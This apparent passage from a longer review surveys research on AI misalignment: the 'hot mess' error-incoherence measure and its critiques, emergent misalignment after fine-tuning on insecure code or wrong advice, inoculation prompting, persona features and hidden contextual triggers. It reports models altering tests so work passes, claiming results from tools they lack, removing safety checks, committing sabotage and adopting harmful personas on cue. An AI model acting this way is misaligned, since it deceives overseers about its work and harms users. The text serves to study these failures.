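Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models are more consistent, while results on a different measure suggest that long tasks make behaviour less consistent. That measure grew out of a 2023 blog post by the researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who cited Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* and proposed that more intelligent entities are less coherent, or more of a "hot mess". He had asked one group of people to rank AI models, animals, famous humans and organisations by intelligence, and another group to rank them by coherence. The entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* calls the survey neat but finds the arguments too weak to significantly support his conclusions.

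Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions with a measurement. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times, in most experiments, and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result lies from the correct one, and variance is how much its results scatter around that average. The main measure, error-incoherence, is the variance summed over all tasks, divided by the error summed the same way. It runs from 0, when the model makes the same errors every time, to 1, when the errors have no consistent direction.

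For programming, they recorded which of a task's automatic tests each attempt passed. If a model passes a given test with probability *p*, its error on that test is 1 − *p* and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so error-incoherence has a simple meaning. It is the chance that a fresh attempt would pass a test that the model has just failed. Three imaginary models on a task with ten tests show how it behaves:

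| How the model fails | Tests failed per attempt, on average | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| Always fails the same two tests | 2 | 0 |
| Fails each test one time in five, independently | 2 | 0.8 |
| Fails each test one time in a thousand, independently | 0.01 | 0.999 |

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, software repair and questions about AI safety. In every setting, the errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Longer reasoning partly reflects harder questions, so they also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts longer than the median were considerably more incoherent than the shorter ones, but succeeded about as often.

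Model size had a mixed effect on how consistent errors were. On general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent ones on the hardest, though the last trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, their consistent error (bias) fell faster than their inconsistent error (variance). The researchers read this as a sign that networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it steadily over many steps.

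They concluded that advanced systems' failures at complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. When the results of several attempts were averaged, doubling the number of attempts halved the variance. But an agent can't use averaging to correct an error once it has sent the email or deleted the file.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), a LessWrong post, argues that the measure has little to do with coherence in the ordinary sense. A system that almost never errs, like the last model in the table, scores as extremely incoherent if its variance is tiny but its bias is far smaller, while a rock scores as perfectly coherent. The post also notes that in another model family, Gemma 3, larger models were more consistent on four of five groups of questions. A reply from the researchers' side accepted that the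 word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment. It suggested the more exact name "cross-sample error-consistency" and said the researchers had not studied whether a model's errors within one attempt follow a pattern.

*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the paper's measure of scatter adds together failures with different causes and remedies. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments can't establish the paper's conclusion, because a plausible explanation unrelated to the models would produce the same results.

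Error-incoherence can mislead about goals in both directions. The CoinRun agent that ran to the right-hand wall missed the coin in much the same way each time, so its errors would count as consistent, though it may have had only a habit. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried many routes to the same end, so their failures might have varied widely if scored on the assigned task. High error-incoherence is evidence that a model is not steering every attempt towards the same wrong result, but the model may still be pursuing a single aim by different means.

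Hägele and colleagues also note a limit on their finding. They divide bias into the gap between what a model does and what its training rewarded, and the gap between what the training rewarded and what people intended. They believe the second gap was negligible in their tasks, which have clear right answers. But a reward can be wrong, for example when it is a score that people can be fooled into giving, and Hägele and colleagues worry that the second gap would then come to dominate the error as models improve.

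## How pretraining changes what reinforcement teaches

If overlapping pretraining data explains why different developers' models state similar preferences, then some of a model's preferences come from text it learned to predict before reinforcement began. In 2022, both sides of the debate traced goals mainly to the history of rewards. Experiments since 2025 suggest that goals can also come from the characters a network learns in pretraining. To predict novels, forum arguments and medical textbooks, a network has to represent many kinds of character, from careful doctors to film villains. If further training rewards one narrow behaviour, it may shift the network towards the kind of character who behaves that way, and the network may pick up that character's other habits too. This broad change would not require varied tasks or a goal built up from reflexes.

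In the earlier toy calculation, varied training raises N, the number of tasks, and pretraining can raise s, how strongly the network represents what the tasks share. If s is 3, training on even a single task puts 90 per cent of the inclination into the shared weight.

### Insecure code and broad misconduct

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts an experiment that Jan Betley and others published in 2025. Betley's team fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model a little further on new examples. In each one, a user asked for help with Python code, and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw and gave no warning. The training was supervised, so the model learned to reproduce the answers it saw and received no reward. Afterwards, the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated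 to programming. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

Two controls help to identify the cause. A model trained on the same requests with secure answers did not become broadly misaligned. Another model trained on the same insecure answers as in the main experiment, but with users who asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. That model also behaved well on the standard questions, so flawed code alone can't explain the change. Betley's team suggested that flawed code implies bad intentions only when the user didn't ask for it.

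The change was also only partial. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the test questions about 20 per cent of the time, and about 65 per cent when the wording evoked a coding task. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that such models can still refuse directly harmful requests, so they differ from models that have merely lost their safety training.

### Reinforcement on wrong answers

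Reinforcement can produce the same effect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments at OpenAI that began with supervised training on advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. For each subject, the researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions with correct answers, obviously wrong answers and subtly wrong ones. Training on either kind of wrong answer made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, but training on the correct ones did not. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, the model suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

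Wang and colleagues then used reinforcement to train o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. One automatic grader rewarded inaccurate answers in four areas, and a second rewarded accurate ones as a control. The models rewarded for inaccuracy became more misaligned as training went on. In supervised training, a model might pick up malice from the wording of the answers it copies, but reinforcement gives it only a numerical reward. Wang and colleagues concluded that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the network already represents it.

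Under reinforcement, versions of o3-mini without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary version, though the supervised experiments showed no such gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that a model's initial behaviour matters more in reinforcement because the model learns from its own attempts. Long training also made the answers less coherent, so the researchers measured misalignment while fewer than 5 per cent of answers were incoherent.

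The original o3-mini often referred to its role as ChatGPT in its written reasoning, while models trained to give wrong answers sometimes referred in theirs to a different identity, such as a "bad boy persona".

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside the network using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into many features that people can try to interpret. They compared GPT-4o's features before and after the harmful training, then strengthened or weakened individual features. One feature had the largest effect on misalignment. In ordinary text it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the toxic persona feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

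Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, did something similar with four openly available models. By strengthening single features, they raised the rate of misaligned answers to as much as 62 per cent. They also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. A feature found by studying a misaligned model might still be a by-product of the training that misaligned it, so *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts the relevant part of the network's activity before any misaligned version of the model exists.

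Models that misbehave seem to move towards different characters depending on how they misbehave, rather than towards a single evil one. In the OpenAI experiments, models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control or to violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. Obviously wrong answers activated features related to sarcasm, and subtly wrong ones activated a feature related to understatement.

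Good conduct can also spread beyond the training tasks. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* that reinforcement on realistic scenarios targeting beneficial traits improved scores on dozens of benchmarks, including in domains the training had not covered. They also report that the gains persisted under adversarial pressure.

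### From cheating to other misconduct

Rewarding wrong advice is an artificial way to train a model. A more realistic case is developers rewarding cheating by accident. Wang and colleagues cite Denison and colleagues (2024), who found that reinforcement on fairly obvious ways of gaming a task led to some subtler and more elaborate gaming. One kind of cheating spread to another, which could mean the model was learning more tricks.

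The OpenAI researchers also studied a model in the o3-mini family that had trained on programming problems with a weak grader. The grader didn't detect when the model altered the tests that checked its code, and by the end of training the model cheated about 80 per cent of the time. A copy trained on the same problems with a stricter grader almost never tried to cheat. Both scored zero on the 44 questions that had exposed the bad-advice models, but the cheating model was more likely to claim results from tools it did not have and to remove a safety check that got in the way of its task. So its misconduct spread beyond altering tests, but mostly to other ways of appearing to succeed.

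A study that Anthropic published in November 2025 found a much wider spread. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues chose programming environments from the company's own production training in which cheating was possible. They taught the model about the available cheats, either by training it on invented documents that described them or by mentioning them in its instructions, and then used reinforcement to reward cheating. The model went on to misbehave well beyond programming tests, including by committing sabotage and cooperating with malicious users.

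Anthropic's researchers next gave the model ordinary safety training, which rewarded it based on ratings of its replies to chat-like requests. According to Dubiński and colleagues, misalignment then disappeared from tests that resembled a chat, but up to 70 per cent of it remained in tests where the model acted as an agent.

In attempts to repeat the finding on openly available models, the models readily learned to cheat, but broader misconduct was inconsistent in some experiments and almost absent in others. This may partly reflect differences between models, or Anthropic's decision to teach the cheats beforehand. The range of cheats may also matter. A model that repeats one simple cheat thousands of times could learn to be a cheater, while one that needs many different exploits could learn techniques without much change in its character. If so, more varied training would make the result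 narrower in this case, contrary to what the toy calculation predicts when s stays fixed.

### Why the same act can teach different lessons

Rewording the instructions during training gave the clearest evidence that the character matters. MacDiarmid's team told the model that cheating was acceptable in these exercises, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model could still cheat and earn reward for it, but according to Dubiński and colleagues the change cut the wider misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent.

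In *The Persona Selection Model*, Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that an AI assistant is roughly a character, called the Assistant, that the network simulates. Pretraining teaches the network a large range of characters, and later training selects and refines one of them. Each training example then counts as evidence about the Assistant, because the network becomes more like the characters that would have given that answer in that situation.

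In the case of cheating, the process would work as follows:

1. The instructions ask for a working program, and the model alters the tests so that a broken program passes.
2. The reward strengthens whatever in the network made that act more likely. This includes general knowledge of how to alter tests, and perhaps also a representation of a character who deceives the people it works for.
3. Because that representation influences replies on many subjects, strengthening it changes conduct in tasks that never involved a test.
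4. If the instructions say that altering the tests is allowed, an honest and obedient character would alter them too. The reward then gives the network little reason to move towards a deceptive one.

An invented example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose a network gives 99 per cent weight to a helpful Assistant and 1 per cent to a malicious one. The helpful Assistant adds an unrequested security flaw 1 time in 100, and the malicious one 50 times in 100. If the network updates by Bayes' rule, one such flaw raises the weight on the malicious character to about 34 per cent, and a second raises it to about 96 per cent. But if the user asks for the flaw, and both characters are equally likely to comply, the weight stays at 1 per cent however many examples the network sees.

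Real training doesn't follow these rules exactly, and Marks and colleagues think the strictest version of this view is too strong for the evidence. They compare the model to a child, who learns to be a bully when praised for bullying but learns acting when praised for playing a bully in a school play.

A second explanation, which doesn't require any characters, is the size of the update. In the trash robot's rule, a reward changes the weights less when the action was already likely. An instruction that permits cheating makes cheating likely from the start, so rewarding it changes the weights less. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) reports a pattern that fits this explanation. The researchers changed the prompts in supervised training to ask outright for the unwanted behaviour, such as code that passes the supplied tests and fails on anything else. Prompts that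 drew out the behaviour more strongly before training were better at preventing the model from learning it.

The two explanations are compatible, and either is a problem for any account that predicts goals from rewards alone. The rewards for a successful cheat can be identical in both versions of Anthropic's training. The versions differ in how the instructions frame the cheat, and the effect of that framing depends on associations the network learned in pretraining. Turner's view that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation still holds, but a "kind of action" must now include what the action implies about the person who does it.

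### A broad character behind a narrow trigger

The results so far favour broad generalization, but Dubiński and colleagues found that generalization can also depend closely on context. They tested several ways of preventing emergent misalignment, asking each model the standard questions with and without a cue from the training data.

| Training | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | Misaligned answers with a cue |
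|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient | 0% | 1.4%, 4.3% and 8.7% on three questions with a sea theme |
| GPT-4o on 20% insecure code and 80% helpful chat | Below 0.4% | 22.3% when told to answer as a Python string |
| GPT-4o on insecure code, then on 10,000 helpful chats | Near 0% | 0.41% when told to answer as a Python string |
| GPT-4.1 on insecure code that the user requested for teaching | Near 0% | 7.1% when the question mentions a class |

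The last row is for the control that had looked clean in the original study. GPT-4o showed almost no such effect after the same training, so the result varies between models. The third row shows that later training on good examples can remove most, but not quite all, of the problem. Wang and colleagues had found that about 120 examples of secure code brought a misaligned GPT-4o almost back to normal, but they tested it on questions that contained no coding cue.

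When the cue is present, the model gives harmful advice and endorses extreme views on many subjects beyond code or fish, as the original misaligned models did. Neither a shard that affects only programming tasks nor a single goal that applies everywhere would produce this pattern. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that training both shifts a model's general tendencies and attaches other tendencies to particular contexts. Adding good data reduces the general shift, but the tendencies attached to contexts can survive.

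This may help explain the Anthropic result, in which safety training on chats made the model behave well in chats but left much of its misconduct in agent tasks. The model could have learned to act as one character in conversation and another in agent tasks. If so, training on more chats would do little to change its behavior there, however many subjects the chats covered.

Inoculation can also leave triggers behind. A separate 2025 paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on insecure code while instructing it to be a malicious, evil assistant. The model then behaved well under ordinary instructions, but telling it that it wrote insecure code, or that it wrote secure code, brought back some of the misconduct.

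In another case, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on innocuous answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting models gave their name as Hitler nearly every time they received that instruction, but rarely or never without it. Some also did so when told never to adopt an unexpected character. A developer who didn't know the training data would have been unlikely to guess which phrases to test.

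These experiments used supervised training, and Dubiński and colleagues think several features of Anthropic's reinforcement learning may have made inoculation more reliable. When they repeated the exact training instruction to GPT-4.1, it gave misaligned answers 21.6 per cent of the time if it had learned from another model's answers, but 11.6 per cent if it had learned from its own, as it does in reinforcement learning. In another model, training on written reasoning as well as answers also reduced the problem. The team didn't test full reinforcement learning, so it is unknown how much of the trigger problem affects production models.

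### Character, style or breakdown

Measured rates of misalignment depend a good deal on how researchers run the tests. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the same answers can receive quite different misalignment scores when the judge or the threshold changes. It also points out that the usual score doesn't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, but the good and bad examples differed in length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Some of the quick recoveries in earlier work may therefore be due more to the data than to the misalignment being shallow.

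The effect is also uneven across questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the model's internal activity on questions before the narrow training to partly predict which ones would draw misaligned answers afterward. This finding supports the idea that pretraining shapes the result, but it is equally consistent with a collection of separate associations and with one coherent character.

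Harmful training may damage the network's ability to keep its characters apart, so that traits of many characters leak into the Assistant instead of a new character taking over. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers this possibility. One test it proposes is to fine-tune a model on harmful data while preserving its ability to imitate different people. If the Assistant still turned harmful, that damage would not be necessary for the change.

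Even a real and stable persona may not have a goal in the sense used here. In many of the tests, the model gives one reply to a question such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It can answer with a plan for domination because that is how a villain talks, just as an actor can deliver a threat without meaning it. To show a goal, researchers would have to block the model's first attempt, as the strike did to the travel policy, and see whether it tried another way. The agent tests in Anthropic's study come closer because the model had to act, but a single act of sabotage could still be a habit of the character it was playing.

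Even if a persona has goals, the system may have others. Marks and colleagues compare several possibilities. In one, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own, so understanding the character is enough to predict its behavior. In another, the network is an alien actor that plays the Assistant for its own purposes and could drop the role. In an intermediate case, the network has a simple mechanism for choosing which character to present. If developers trained it to keep users talking, it might learn to pick whichever character the current user found most engaging, even though none of the characters cared about engagement.

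The same could happen with scores. A network might use an honest character with one grader and a flattering one with another, and so pursue the score even though none of its characters wants it. Interviewing the character, or even reading its reasoning, might then reveal no sign of that aim.

Marks and colleagues expect the persona account to hold best when reinforcement adds little to what pretraining taught. Programs that learned chess and Go from scratch pursue victory without any human characters to draw on, so reinforcement can build such behaviour by itself. Much heavier reinforcement, or tasks unlike anything a human character does, could produce aims that belong to no persona. They saw no sign that the account predicted behaviour less well during 2025, when reinforcement grew substantially, though they call this an intuitive judgment. Reinforcement does seem to make models reason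 more about how their tasks are scored and overseen. OpenAI has reported that such reasoning increased in o3 and newer models over some stretches of training aimed at capabilities, in games as well as in safety tests.
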